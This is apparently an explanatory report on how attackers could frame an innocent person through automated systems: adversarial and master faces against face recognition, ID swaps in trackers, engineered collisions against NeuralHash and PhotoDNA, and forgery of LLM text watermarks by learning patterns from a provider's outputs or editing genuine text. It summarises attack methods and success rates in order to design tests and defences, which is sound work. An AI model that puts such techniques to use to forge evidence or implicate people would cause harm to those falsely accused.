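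Paik and colleagues show that master faces, like chance lookalikes, are more likely to produce a match on a longer list, such as a police or shop watchlist. Applying their results for five attempts against Amazon to a list of 1,000 people gives about a 42% chance of a match with five strangers' faces and 79% with five master faces. This assumes that the people on the list are independent of one another, that the camera captures the faces as well as a digital file would, and that the system compares the new face with each record separately. NIST notes that a significant minority of systems do not compare records separately, so those must be tested on a full list.

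Some searches have no threshold. Slides by Grother, of NIST, distinguish "lights out" identification, in which the system itself decides whether there is a match, from investigation, in which it returns the closest candidates for a person to review. In an investigation, a framer only needs Anna to rank highly, whatever her score. The patches that Claudel and colleagues tested raised the average similarity to the chosen target from 18% to 48%, while similarity to random people stayed near 20%. A score of 48% might fail a threshold and still put the target at the top of a list that does not include the wearer.

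Camera quality affects the live-face check as well as the match. In *Long-Range Video Presentation Attack Detection*, Igene, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) note that the checks used at borders and airports assume a face less than about a metre away. They tested detection from 1 to 100 metres. With a high-resolution camera, the system caught nearly every fake at every distance. With a lower-resolution mobile camera, detection got much worse beyond 50 metres, and at 75 metres one model correctly classified only 55% of the people using props to cover their faces. Buying better cameras can fix part of this problem.

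Anti-spoofing checks often have a more modest purpose. In surveillance, they may only have to ignore faces on posters and screens, according to *Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022), a survey of the field. A supplier who says that a watchlist system has "liveness detection" may mean only that. A check at the camera cannot help if the police search with a still image that somebody sent them.

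### Swapping two people's labels

A camera network can also flag the wrong person without misidentifying a face. Tracking software numbers each person in view and predicts where they will be in the next frame. If a guard has marked person 0 as a suspect, the system treats whoever currently has that number as the suspect.

Wang, Man and colleagues showed in *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* that an attacker can pass their tracking ID number to somebody nearby by moving in a way the software predicts badly. The attacker needs to see the camera and the victim, but need not wear anything unusual or alter the video. In simulation, an attacker who knew the tracking method succeeded every time. The same movements worked up to 93% of the time against five other trackers.

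Attacks by people on a real terrace succeeded less often. When attacker and victim wore similar clothes, the success rate ranged from 0% to 45% across six trackers. But these trackers also swapped labels in up to 14% of cases when people crossed paths without any attack, so part of the 45% may be ordinary error. StrongSORT, a slower tracker that also compares appearance and adjusts its predictions, never failed on the terrace, but it failed in 15% of attempts in one test with a camera on a car.

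The trackers that Wang and colleagues tested mostly follow the nearest plausible shape, so it would be sensible to check a suspect's identity again after two people cross paths. The researchers suggest adding depth sensors or a second camera, and using better models of how people move. Comparing clothing also helps some trackers, at least when people dress differently.

### Defences against an attacker who knows about them

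Each defence misses different attacks. A live-face check can reject a photograph, but not a person wearing patterned glasses, because their face is live. Hiding match scores does nothing against a mask. Limits on attempts slow down someone at a login screen, but they don't stop a person from walking past a shop camera every day.

Changing the network's training may do more. Kim and colleagues tested two such changes against their own attack at a false match rate of one in a million. One reduced the attack's success rate to 41%, and the other to 0.13%. The second result is impressive, but they did not adapt the attack to the new training.

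Defences often do well until someone designs an attack around them. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested defences against patches that hide people or objects from detection software. Several largely failed against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows how the defence works. The ones that held up better used complex or randomised models, or looked for properties that a patch needs in order to work.

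*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) shows how a perfect score can mislead. Its defence stopped every attack in videos of people wearing specially patterned clothes, but the clothes were designed to fool detectors with no defence. The paper acknowledges that this is a weaker test, and also reports digital tests against attackers who adapt to the defence. None of these tests involved faces, so the exact results may not carry over, but a buyer of face recognition should ask whether the people who tested a defence knew how it worked.

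### Is there a real case?

There seems to be no public record of anyone using an adversarial face to frame a chosen person. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes a different failure, in which police treated search results as grounds for arrest and arrested the wrong people. The published attacks use digital files, open-source systems or the researchers' own faces. *From Pixels to Reality* (2026) observes that studies of physical attacks rarely include commercial cameras whose software is secret, so nobody outside the suppliers knows much about how well those cameras would resist such attacks.

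For most buyers today, photographs and masks are probably more realistic threats than mathematically designed faces, so it makes sense to test those two first.

### A test plan

The test should still measure the false match rate, because accidental matches are common, but it should also include deliberate attacks. Testers should recruit people who agree to be impersonated and use the same threshold, cameras and list size that the buyer will use.

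| What to measure | Who attacks, and how | Result that should bar the use |
|---|---|---|
| How often a fake passes both the live-face check and the match | Outsiders with a photograph, a screen or a realistic mask of the target | For logins, 7 or more successes in 100 with any type of fake |
| How often a watchlist names the chosen person | The same outsiders, at the farthest distance the system will cover | For automatic action against a person, any attack that testers can repeat |
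| How high the chosen person ranks among candidates | The same outsiders, with no threshold | For treating rank as evidence, the target repeatedly comes near the top |
| How often the system names an uninvolved person | All attackers, counting every name returned | A rate clearly above the rate without an attack |
| How often anyone on the list matches within the permitted attempts | Testers who have bought the same recognition service | A rate above the limit the buyer set for accidental matches |
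| How often a tracker swaps labels | Walkers who know how the tracker works | For carrying a suspect's label past a crossing without a new check, more swaps than in ordinary crossings |

The limit for logins comes from a standard. The other limits are judgements, and they are deliberately strict where the system acts on its own, because the person it identifies cannot object before it acts.

Results should cover whole visits as well as single frames, since one bad frame may be enough to raise an alarm. They should also list each pair of attacker and target separately. In the eyeglass experiment, an average would have hidden that some impersonations always worked and others never did once there was a threshold. Forty-two failed attempts in a row show, with 95% confidence, that an attack succeeds less than 7% of the time, but only if the attempts are independent, which repeated attempts by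 one person at one target are not.

Simulation can help testers choose which attacks to try on real people. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) tested face paint meant to prevent recognition, first on edited pictures and then in 1,120 photographs of 20 volunteers. The paint worked less well in the photographs than in the edited pictures, but the rankings of the patterns and of the recognition models were generally the same. A buyer can therefore reasonably use a supplier's simulated results to identify the worst attack, but should decide whether to use the system based on tests with real cameras. Testers who know every defence in the system should run the final round, and the buyer should repeat it whenever the supplier changes the recognition model.

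## Checking files against lists of illegal images

Online services look for known images of child sexual abuse much as a watchlist system looks for faces. They compute a short code from each picture a user uploads and compare it with a list of codes from pictures that child protection organisations have confirmed as illegal. In the United States, a service that finds a match must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which coordinates with the police, according to *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024). Few accusations do more damage to an innocent person, so anyone who runs such a system needs to know who could cause a false one.

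### Perceptual and cryptographic hashes

A hash function turns a file of any size into a code of fixed length, called a hash. With a cryptographic hash function, changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash. This makes the function ideal for checking that nobody has altered a file, but it would miss a copy of an illegal picture that somebody had resized or saved again. A perceptual hash function gives similar-looking pictures the same or nearly the same hash, so it can still find such copies.

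*Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, by Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, describes the similar steps that most perceptual hash functions follow. The software scales the picture to a standard size, measures features such as how the brightness changes across it, and turns the measurements into a string of bits. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed in 2009, does this with ordinary image processing and produces 1,152 bits. Apple's NeuralHash, from 2021, uses a neural network and produces 96 bits.

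Two different files with the same hash are a collision. Every hash function has collisions, because there are far more possible files than hashes. A cryptographic hash function is collision-resistant if no attacker can feasibly find a collision. A perceptual hash function cannot have this property, because a picture and its resized copy are different files that are supposed to have the same hash.

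Designers can still aim for a weaker property, that nobody can find two different-looking pictures with the same hash. Even this is hard to achieve, because a small change to a picture makes a small change to its perceptual hash, so an attacker can tell whether an edit has brought the hash closer to a target. A cryptographic hash gives no such hint, because any edit changes it unpredictably. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel consider it an open problem whether any perceptual hash function could resist attackers who know how it works.

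### Natural and engineered collisions

In a natural collision, two unaltered pictures happen to have the same hash, much like a chance lookalike in face recognition. This can put an innocent person under suspicion, but nobody has targeted that person. In an engineered collision, somebody has altered a picture to produce the match.

To frame Anna, an attacker must engineer a harmless-looking picture whose hash matches one on the list, and the picture must end up in Anna's account. Two holiday photos that collide with each other would not work, because their shared hash is not on the list. The attacker must therefore be able to compute the hash function and know at least one hash on the list, but needs no access to Anna's device or the service's systems.

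A low rate of natural collisions says little about how hard this is, just as a low false match rate says little about impersonation.

### Apple's plan of 2021

In August 2021, Apple announced that it would check photos on their way to iCloud Photos, its online storage service. The plan had more safeguards than most, and it would have worked as follows:

1. The phone computes the NeuralHash of each photo and compares it with a list stored on the phone. Apple has scrambled the list with a secret key so that the phone's owner cannot read it, as Caudill (2021) explained.
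2. The phone uploads the encrypted result with an encrypted low-resolution copy of the photo.
3. Apple can decrypt the copies only after the account reaches a minimum number of matches. Apple expected to start with 30, according to MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021).
4. Apple's servers check the decrypted copies with a second, independent perceptual hash, chosen to reject photos that somebody has altered to fool NeuralHash.
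5. An Apple employee looks at whatever remains, and reports the account only if the pictures show abuse.

Apple also planned for someone tampering with the list. SlashGear's *Apple CSAM Detection Failsafe System Explained* reported that Apple would discard any hash that appeared in only one country's lists. If a government still managed to add the hash of a protest poster, for example, the reviewers would see a poster and report nothing. Apple argued, in a passage that 9to5Mac quoted, that the government would have to coerce the reviewers as well.

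Caudill noticed early that Apple's first documents did not discuss crafted images. Within weeks, researchers had extracted NeuralHash and produced different-looking pictures with the same hash. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel describe work by Struppek and colleagues, who made a picture match a chosen hash with changes too small to see.

These collisions defeated the first of the five steps and showed that an outsider could cause false matches at will. With enough false matches, Apple's staff could have seen somebody's private photos. Nobody showed that a crafted picture could also get past the second hash and the reviewer, so the collisions did not prove that the whole system would have reported an innocent person.

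Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022, according to the list of earlier posts in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025). NeuralHash is still on Apple's devices, and the company has not disclosed what it does there.

### How many bits a hash is worth

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel wanted to know how often unaltered pictures collide. The usual yardstick is the birthday estimate, named after the surprisingly high chance that two people in a room share a birthday. Among *n* pictures there are about *n*²/2 pairs. If hashes have *b* bits and every hash is equally likely, each pair collides with probability 1/2^*b*, so the expected number of colliding pairs is

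*n*²/2^(*b*+1).

For a 96-bit hash, this reaches one half when *n* is 2^48, or about 280 trillion pictures, which is roughly when the first collision should appear.

The researchers hashed 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces with NeuralHash. The first collision between two visibly different pictures came after about 70,000 photographs, or roughly 2^16. With *n* at 2^16, the estimate reaches one half when *b* is 32, so for face photographs the 96-bit hash resisted collisions about as well as an ideal 32-bit hash. The whole collection contained 12 such collisions, which gives an equivalent length of 30.7 bits. A collection of pictures without people contained none.

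Unbalanced bits, which take one value more often than the other, account for some of the missing bits. If a bit equals 1 in a fraction *p* of pictures, two unrelated pictures agree on it with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². That is 50% for a balanced bit and 68% for one that equals 1 in 80% of pictures. On faces, 30 of the 96 bits were clearly unbalanced, but this alone would only have moved the first collision from 2^48 to about 2^43.5 pictures. Most of the loss must come from bits that vary together, presumably because portraits have so much in common. Blurring made collisions come sooner, and with heavily blurred pictures the first came after about 3,100.

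PhotoDNA's much longer hash helped less than one might expect. PhotoDNA treats two pictures as a match when the distance between their hashes is below a limit that Microsoft does not publish, so the researchers used two limits that earlier studies had recommended. They also checked how many near-identical pictures each function failed to match.

| Function and setting | Length of hash | False matches among 202,599 face photos | Effective length | Near-identical pictures missed |
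|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash, exact matches only | 96 bits | 12 | 30.7 bits | 65% |
| PhotoDNA, stricter limit | 1,152 bits | 1 | 34.2 bits | 24% |
| PhotoDNA, looser limit | 1,152 bits | 32 | 29.2 bits | 18% |

The 65% figure probably makes NeuralHash look worse than it is, because Apple's documents indicate that it would have counted near matches too. The photographs were also mostly frontal portraits, and more than 70% showed white people. The researchers asked organisations that hold real abuse images to let them test on those, but had received no positive response when they submitted the paper.

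### Crafted pictures against PhotoDNA

Engineered collisions have become much easier to produce. *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) presents a mathematical description of PhotoDNA that gave the same outputs on a large set of test images. It shows that the function is simple enough for standard optimisation methods to work backwards from a target hash.

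Their attacks succeeded close to 100% of the time and took seconds or minutes on a personal laptop. Earlier attacks took hours on parallel machines and produced only near matches. The new ones also produced exact matches, and could alter a picture slightly so that PhotoDNA no longer recognised it.

Deryck and colleagues conclude that it is easy to incriminate someone by sending them a picture whose hash is close to that of an illegal image. Their experiments strongly support the claim that such a picture can trigger a match. Whether the victim is then reported depends on what the service does after the match, which the experiments did not test.

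### The published error rates

Companies and officials have defended both systems by citing very low error rates. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging any given account at less than one in one trillion per year. In 2023 the European Commission said PhotoDNA's false positive rate was no more than "1 in 50 billion, based on testing".

Apple's figure of one in a trillion applies to accounts, not individual pictures, and depends on the minimum of 30 matches. In Apple's own tests, NeuralHash made 3 false matches in 100 million images, and the company assumed a worse rate of one in a million to be safe, according to the news report *Apple to tune CSAM system to keep one in a trillion false positive deactivation threshold*. If false matches are independent and an account has *m* of them on average, the chance of 30 or more is the sum of *m*^*k* e^(−*m*)/*k*! for *k* from 30 upwards. At Apple's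 assumed rate, an account with 10,000 photos would have 0.01 false matches on average, and the chance of reaching 30 is far below one in a trillion.

The result is much less reassuring with 30.7 effective bits. Suppose the list holds a million pictures of faces and Anna's account holds 10,000 different ones. Each picture in her account has about a 1 in 1,700 chance of a false match, so she can expect about six. Her chance of reaching 30 is about one in a trillion, but it rises to about 1 in 270,000 if she has 20,000 pictures. These accounts are invented, but they show how much the claim depends on what people photograph and how long the list is. The matches also may not be independent, because forty shots of the same child in the same pose could all falsely match the same listed picture.

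The number for PhotoDNA has a weaker basis. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced it to a 2019 report by Farid, who does not explain there how he arrived at it. The same number had appeared in 2008, when Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid set out the requirements for such a technology.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel estimate false positive rates for the two functions from about 1 in 1,000 to more than 1 in 10, depending on the pictures and the scale. Comparing these rates with the 1 in 50 billion claimed for PhotoDNA is somewhat unfair, because they count pictures that collide with any other picture in a very large collection, whereas a service compares uploads only with its list. At the stricter limit, they found one false match among about 20 billion pairs of photographs, so the claim is roughly right for a single comparison. But the 2008 requirement was about misclassifying a picture, and each picture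 is compared with the whole list. With a million faces on the list, about 1 in 20,000 innocent face photos would match, which is far more than claimed.

Apple told the researchers that it had reproduced all their results, acknowledged the problems and was looking for solutions. The researchers describe their discussions with Microsoft as constructive and say their PhotoDNA results are accurate for the version now in use.

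### What each safeguard stops

Apple's design combined several safeguards that other services can adopt separately. Each works differently against accidents and against a framer.

| Safeguard | Accidental matches | Crafted pictures | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minimum number of matches | Far fewer accounts flagged, if matches are independent | Little protection: 30 pictures take about 30 times the work of one | Batches of similar photos that match together |
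| A secret second hash | Rejects most of them, if it errs on different pictures | Should reject most, because the attacker cannot test against it | A leak of the second function, or an insider who knows it |
| Human review before a report | Rejects pictures that are plainly harmless | Rejects these too, however good the match | Strangers see private photos; genuine files that someone else planted |
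| Scanning on the server | No direct effect | Makes the function harder to study, while it stays secret | No access to end-to-end encrypted content |
| Scanning on the device | No direct effect | Puts the function in every attacker's hands | Expansion to other files on the device |

Human review is the most important safeguard against crafted pictures. These pictures must look harmless, because otherwise the attacker would have to handle illegal material and Anna would probably delete them. A reviewer who looks at one will therefore see that it is harmless. If an attacker plants a real illegal file instead, the reviewer will correctly confirm what it shows but still not know who put it there.

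The second hash is promising, but no one seems to have published a test of one against attackers. It also depends on a secret, which may be hard to keep. Microsoft never released the PhotoDNA algorithm, but leaked code let outsiders compute its hashes, and Deryck and colleagues have now described the mathematics. An operator should plan for the second function to leak too and be able to replace it.

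A longer hash might reduce accidental matches, but it would carry more information about the picture. Deryck and colleagues could already recover rough shapes from a PhotoDNA hash. This is serious when the hashes come from pictures of abused children, and it is one reason not to copy the list onto every phone.

### Server or device

With end-to-end encryption, only the people in a conversation can read it, so a server cannot check the files they send. Client-side scanning gets around this by checking each file on the user's device before encryption. Apple's plan worked this way, even though iCloud photos were not end-to-end encrypted at the time. The blog Educated Guesswork suggested that Apple might have been preparing to introduce such encryption. It also pointed out that Apple had chosen to scan only photos being uploaded to iCloud, and that no technical barrier prevented wider scanning.

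Putting the function on the device also has the advantage that outside experts can inspect it. Educated Guesswork noted that Apple relied on this when it claimed that people could verify its system. But an attacker can inspect the function too. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel took the NeuralHash model they tested from an ordinary iPhone.

Scanning unencrypted uploads on a server avoids some of this exposure. The operator can keep the list and a second hash secret, and change either without updating every phone. But users have to trust the operator not to add other material to the list, and they are less likely to find out if it does. A specification for either design should therefore include the operator and whoever supplies the list among the possible framers.

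### The case for hash matching

Hash matching finds a known picture wherever someone posts it, without anyone having to look at it each time. For people whose abuse was photographed years ago, this may be the only practical way to keep the pictures from circulating. Hannah Swirsky of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that helps services find and remove abuse images, called it "a tried and trusted form" of detection in *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material as new laws force porn sites* (2026), a UK government press release. False matches are also manageable when people check them. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, reported a false positive rate of 0.12% for 2024 after appeals, according to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel.

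The critics' best evidence is that people who deliberately share illegal pictures can escape detection by altering them slightly, while ordinary users may lose an account over a false match. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024), which compared PhotoDNA, NeuralHash and Meta's PDQ, adds that organisations often deploy such hash functions without enough security evaluation. Critics also worry that a government could extend a scanner built for abuse images to political material.

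The strength of these objections depends on how matching is used. They are weakest where a service scans unencrypted uploads and a trained person looks at each match before anyone reports it. Even a function that misses a quarter of altered copies catches a lot of material there, and a false match mostly wastes a reviewer's time. The objections are much stronger against scanning every phone, because the number of innocent pictures is enormous and attackers can study the function for as long as they like. Treating a match as proof against the account holder is the hardest use to defend, since anyone with a laptop and a target hash may be able to create a file that matches.

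Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel oppose client-side scanning even with a perfect hash function, because it could be misused. But they don't ask services to stop looking for abuse images, and they think their findings are unlikely to make companies stop.

### The law in the EU and the UK

A temporary EU regulation lets services voluntarily scan for abuse images until 3 April 2028, but it does not cover end-to-end encrypted messages (*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control*, 2026). Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo scan voluntarily, according to Reuter (2026) in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*.

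The EU's institutions are negotiating permanent rules for scanning, which critics call Chat Control, and have scheduled the final talks for 8 December 2026. In early December they still disagreed about whom services may scan. The Council, which represents the member states, wants to make voluntary scanning permanent. At least nine governments want it to cover new images and attempts to groom children as well as known images. The Parliament wants to allow scanning only of particular suspects and only with a judge's permission, according to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026).

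The negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out. But Reuter reports that in a document leaked on 1 December, Ireland, which chairs the Council's meetings, proposes dropping the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could permit client-side scanning. *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026), a campaigner's account, says nearly 600 security and privacy scientists have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning.

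The difference between known and new images matters for framing because a reviewer can compare an upload flagged as a known image with the original. A search for new images relies on software to classify what a picture shows, so the reviewer has no original to compare it with.

On 16 November 2026 the UK regulator Ofcom announced stronger rules, including more hash matching, in *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026). According to the government's press release, pornography sites will have to use hash matching to find abuse images, and other platforms will have to use it against terrorist material. Services should also ban users who share abuse images and stop them from returning.

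According to the press release, one advantage is that a platform can remove a matching file "without anyone having to see it first". This is reasonable for removal alone, because a mistake removes only a picture, which the service can restore. If the service also banned or reported the user at that point, it would be acting before a person had looked at the picture, which is the check most likely to expose a crafted one. A service can remove the file automatically, then have a trained reviewer compare it with the listed original before taking any action against the user.

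## Choosing a text watermark that resists forgery

Hash matching recognises only files already on a list. An AI company that wants to recognise new text from its model usually relies on a watermark instead. The watermark is good evidence only if outsiders cannot forge it.

### How a favoured-word watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before choosing each token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In the most studied kind of watermark, a secret key and the last few tokens determine a favoured set, which contains a share γ of the vocabulary. The watermark makes the model more likely to choose tokens from this set, but it can still choose others. The set changes at each step. Readers rarely notice the watermark because most sentences can continue in several ways.

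Anyone with the key can work out which tokens were favoured at each step and count how many of them the text contains. If a text has *T* tokens and *g* of them are favoured, the detector computes

*z* = (*g* − γ*T*) / √(γ(1 − γ)*T*).

Here γ*T* is the expected number of favoured tokens in a text written without the key, and the square root is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation around that number. With 200 tokens and γ at 0.25, the expected number is 50 and the standard deviation is about 6.1. If the detector counts 90 favoured tokens, *z* is 40 divided by 6.1, or about 6.5. A common threshold is 4, which Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) also use in *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks*. Fewer than one in a billion texts whose words were unrelated to the key would reach 90.

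Like a low false match rate, a high *z* rules out chance but not forgery, because a forger chooses words that seem to fit the key. Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, point out that the usual guarantee against false positives covers only people who have never seen the model's output. It therefore excludes forgers, but also some honest people, such as a student who reads a chatbot's watermarked answer and then rewrites it thoroughly for an essay.

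### Learning the pattern from a provider's outputs

The watermark's key is secret, but it affects everything the model writes. An attacker who collects enough of a provider's output can estimate which tokens the watermark favours and have another model write new text that favours them too. The attacker needs only ordinary access to the provider's service, not the key or the detector.

*Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) showed that an attacker could forge a watermark cheaply. The attacker spent $42, at the prices of the time, to collect 30,000 responses from the watermarked model, and could then produce any number of forgeries. The researchers set the detector to accept at most 1 in 1,000 ordinary texts and counted only forgeries that GPT-4 rated as well written. On average, more than 80% of these passed, even though earlier work had considered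 this version of the watermark safe. Harmful texts passed about as often as harmless ones, although the attacker had learned from harmless responses. An attacker who could also query the detector and keep the best of five attempts would have succeeded almost every time.

At the time, the researchers knew of no company using such a watermark. By October 2024, prominent consumer products were using watermarks from the same family, according to Gloaguen and colleagues.

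The most recent comparison of attacks is by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkSec*. Its forgery test is small, covering one family of favoured-word watermarks, one model of 8 billion parameters and 100 forgeries in each of four settings. The detector accepted 98% to 100% of the best forger's texts, but only 56% to 80% of the text that the watermarked model had really written. With an automatic check on writing quality, the forger's success rate fell to between 47% and 64%. This forger also needs more access than the one from 2024, because it sends the model chosen prompts and sees the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. A provider can refuse to reveal those scores.

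In the same test, the 2024 method got at most 1% of its forgeries accepted, but this doesn't show that the method no longer works. In *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection*, Aremu, Hussein and colleagues (2025) used attackers modelled on it, and with 10,000 responses these forged harmful texts 63% to 79% of the time. The watermark they tested boosted its favoured tokens more strongly than the one in *MarkSec*, which probably gave the attackers more to learn from, and the models also differed. A forgery rate quoted by a supplier is therefore of little use without the settings behind it.

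The problem extends beyond one design. *RLSpoofer* (2026) describes a forger that knows neither the details of the watermark nor the detector's outputs, and reports serious weaknesses after testing six watermarking schemes.

### Changing the meaning of genuine text

The second way to create a false attribution is to edit a single genuine response. In *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024) edited a watermarked paragraph about Alan Turing, changing his year of birth from 1912 to 1950, his nationality to American and his work on chemistry to musicology. The paragraph's watermark score was 5.98 both before and after the edits. The researchers then had GPT-4 falsify a large set of responses by changing a few words in each, and about 94% still scored above 4. They read 100 of these and found that 92 were fluent and either wrong or opposite in meaning to the original.

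In the worked example, replacing ten of the 200 tokens removes little of the signal. If the favoured set depends only on the previous token, each replacement affects two tokens, the new one and the one after it. The favoured share of those 20 tokens falls from 45% to 25% on average, so *g* falls by about 4 and *z* falls from 6.5 to 5.9.

Stronger watermarks do not prevent forgery and may make it easier. Designers want a watermark to survive small edits, because otherwise a cheat could remove it by swapping a few words. But a small edit can also reverse a text's meaning, as when "the drug is safe" becomes "the drug is not safe". With a single signal, a designer has to either accept every text close to a genuine one, including those that say the opposite, or reject every edited text, which makes the detector easy to evade. Pang and colleagues conclude that a robust watermark by itself is not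 suitable as proof of authenticity.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, tested how well four existing watermarks, each used alone, reveal edits. They set each watermark's score threshold to falsely flag 1% of intact texts. None caught more than 23.1% of the altered texts. One watermark, which ties its signal to the meaning of the preceding text so that it survives rewording, caught none of the texts in which the researchers had swapped tokens at random.

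Researchers had earlier described a different trade-off, in which a favoured set that depends on more of the preceding tokens makes the pattern harder to learn but makes each edit more damaging. Jovanović and colleagues dispute that designers can trade one risk for the other. A version that used more context was harder to forge, though 54% to 77% of forgeries still passed. But an attacker who has learned the pattern can also avoid it, and this knowledge raised a standard paraphrasing tool's success rate at removing the recommended watermark from almost nothing to over 80%. A watermark that is easy to learn is therefore easier both to forge and to remove. The conflict over small edits is harder to avoid, because it remains even if nobody can learn anything about the key.

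### A second signal that breaks

One way to resist forgery is to put two signals in the same text. In the design by Feng and colleagues, the first signal depends only on the previous token, so it survives most edits. The second depends on all the preceding text, so an edit ruins it from that point on. If both signals are strong, the detector reports the text as intact. If only the first is strong, it reports tampering, and if the first is weak, it reports no watermark.

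On two small models, this design caught between 89.5% and 100% of altered texts, again with false alarms on 1% of intact ones. After automatic paraphrasing, it still identified the source of 79% to 92% of texts, close to the rate for ordinary watermarks. But the altered texts had either a reversed sentiment or 5% to 10% of their tokens replaced. A single change in the last sentence leaves most of the second signal in place, and the researchers defer that case to future work. *DualGuard* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) also combines two signals, and aims to trace such forgeries as well as detect them.

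A report of tampering means that the company should not have to answer for the exact wording. It does not imply bad faith, because an editor who tidies up a chatbot's press release will also trigger a report.

### Randomised key selection

Aremu and colleagues propose a defense against attackers who learn to forge a watermark by studying the provider's responses. The provider holds several keys and picks one at random for each response. The detector tries all of them and accepts a text as genuine only if exactly one key matches. An attacker who learns from many responses learns a mixture of patterns, so their forgery tends to match two or more keys.

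The method comes with a limit on how often forgeries can succeed. Suppose there are *r* keys and a forgery matches each of them independently with the same probability *p*. The chance that it matches exactly one is

*rp*(1 − *p*)^(*r*−1) ≤ (1 − 1/*r*)^(*r*−1),

however many responses the attacker has collected. With four keys the limit is 42%. Adding more keys never brings it below about 37%, so this is nothing like the negligible probability that cryptographers ask for.

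The measured results were much better than the limit. Attackers of the 2024 type succeeded in forging harmful texts 64% to 87% of the time with one key, and 15% to 26% with four. The success rate of a second attack, which trains a model on the provider's responses, fell from 74%–82% to 1%–6%. However, the detector missed 3% of genuine texts with four keys and none with one, because each extra key adds a chance of an accidental match and the provider has to raise the threshold to compensate.

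All this depends on the attacker being unable to sort the responses by key. Forgery succeeded up to 65% of the time when the attacker had examples labelled with the right key. Attackers without labels reached 62% against the simplest watermark, which favours the same tokens throughout, and 45% against one that takes the preceding tokens into account. A buyer should give these figures more weight than the 42%, because a determined attacker will try to sort the responses.

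Random keys don't protect against small edits, since an edited response still carries the one key it started with. An honest user who pastes together parts of two answers may produce a text that matches two keys, so the researchers recommend that providers review such texts instead of automatically calling them forgeries.

### Telling forged text from genuine text

An attacker who learns a watermark copies it imperfectly, having seen common sequences of words many times and rare ones hardly ever. A forgery therefore tends to contain the tokens the watermark favours where the wording is common and to miss them where it is unusual, while the real key works equally well on both. Gloaguen and colleagues built a statistical test on this difference. Very predictable wording can create a similar pattern in genuine text, so the test compares the text with a fresh continuation of the same opening,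 written by the provider's model.

For texts of 3,000 tokens (roughly 2,000 English words), the test caught at least 91% of forgeries while wrongly flagging about 1% of genuine texts. For texts of 500 tokens, it caught between 16% and 62%, depending on the attack and the watermark. A provider can combine several texts from the same source to reach the necessary length, which may work against a campaign of fake articles but will not help much with a single fake paragraph, which is enough to cause a scandal.

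The test offers no guarantee. It relies on gaps in what the attacker has learned, and the researchers expect that attackers who choose their queries adaptively may leave fewer traces. It also does not cover forgeries made by changing a few words of genuine text or by using a stolen key.

### Watermarks built on digital signatures

Any change to a text invalidates an ordinary digital signature, so anyone could remove one with a trivial edit. The difficulty is designing a watermark that tolerates edits but still resists forgery.

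*Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (Song and Shahabi, 2025) defines correct attribution using a hypothetical log of everything the model has written and an explicit rule for which texts the log supports. A detector is wrong whenever its result differs from the one this rule gives. Few providers could check every text against such a log, and a watermark is meant to substitute for that check.

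Two months later, Lin and colleagues published a construction that comes close to this ideal. An attacker collects responses from the model and then submits a text *t*. Except with negligible probability, the following must hold:

the detector accepts *t* ⇔ *t* is close to part of some response that the attacker received.

This condition provides resistance to forgery, because text unlike anything the model wrote will fail, and robustness to edits, because text close to something it wrote will pass. The false paragraph about Turing would therefore still pass. A further property, called recoverability, requires the detector to return the original passage as well, so a reader who sees 1912 beside 1950 can tell that the year was changed. This seems the most convincing answer to edits that change meaning, because it lets a person compare the two passages and judge whether the meaning has changed.

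For now it is a mathematical construction, and its proof covers substitutions but not insertions or deletions. Inserting the word "not" is outside it.

Feng and colleagues ran the published code for Bileve, an earlier scheme, and found that the signature check failed on 91.1% of unaltered texts. The signature covered the model's tokens, but the same sentence can split into tokens in more than one way, so the detector often reconstructed different tokens from the ones the model had signed. When the researchers supplied the original tokens, every text passed. Checking one text took 144 seconds, and the writing was noticeably less natural.

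### Watermarks that name a customer

Some watermarks encode a customer number so the provider can trace a text to an account. Jovanović et al. and Gloaguen et al. both warn that a forger could then incriminate a particular customer. Framing a customer is more serious than framing a company, which can search its own records and publish a denial.

Accidental matches also increase with the number of keys. On the usual bell-curve approximation, an unmarked text scores above 4 about once in 30,000 tries. If each of a million customers has a separate key and the detector tries them all, an unmarked text will match about 30 customers. Keeping the chance of any accidental match to 1% requires a threshold of about 5.6. The 200-token example would still exceed that, but many shorter texts would not.

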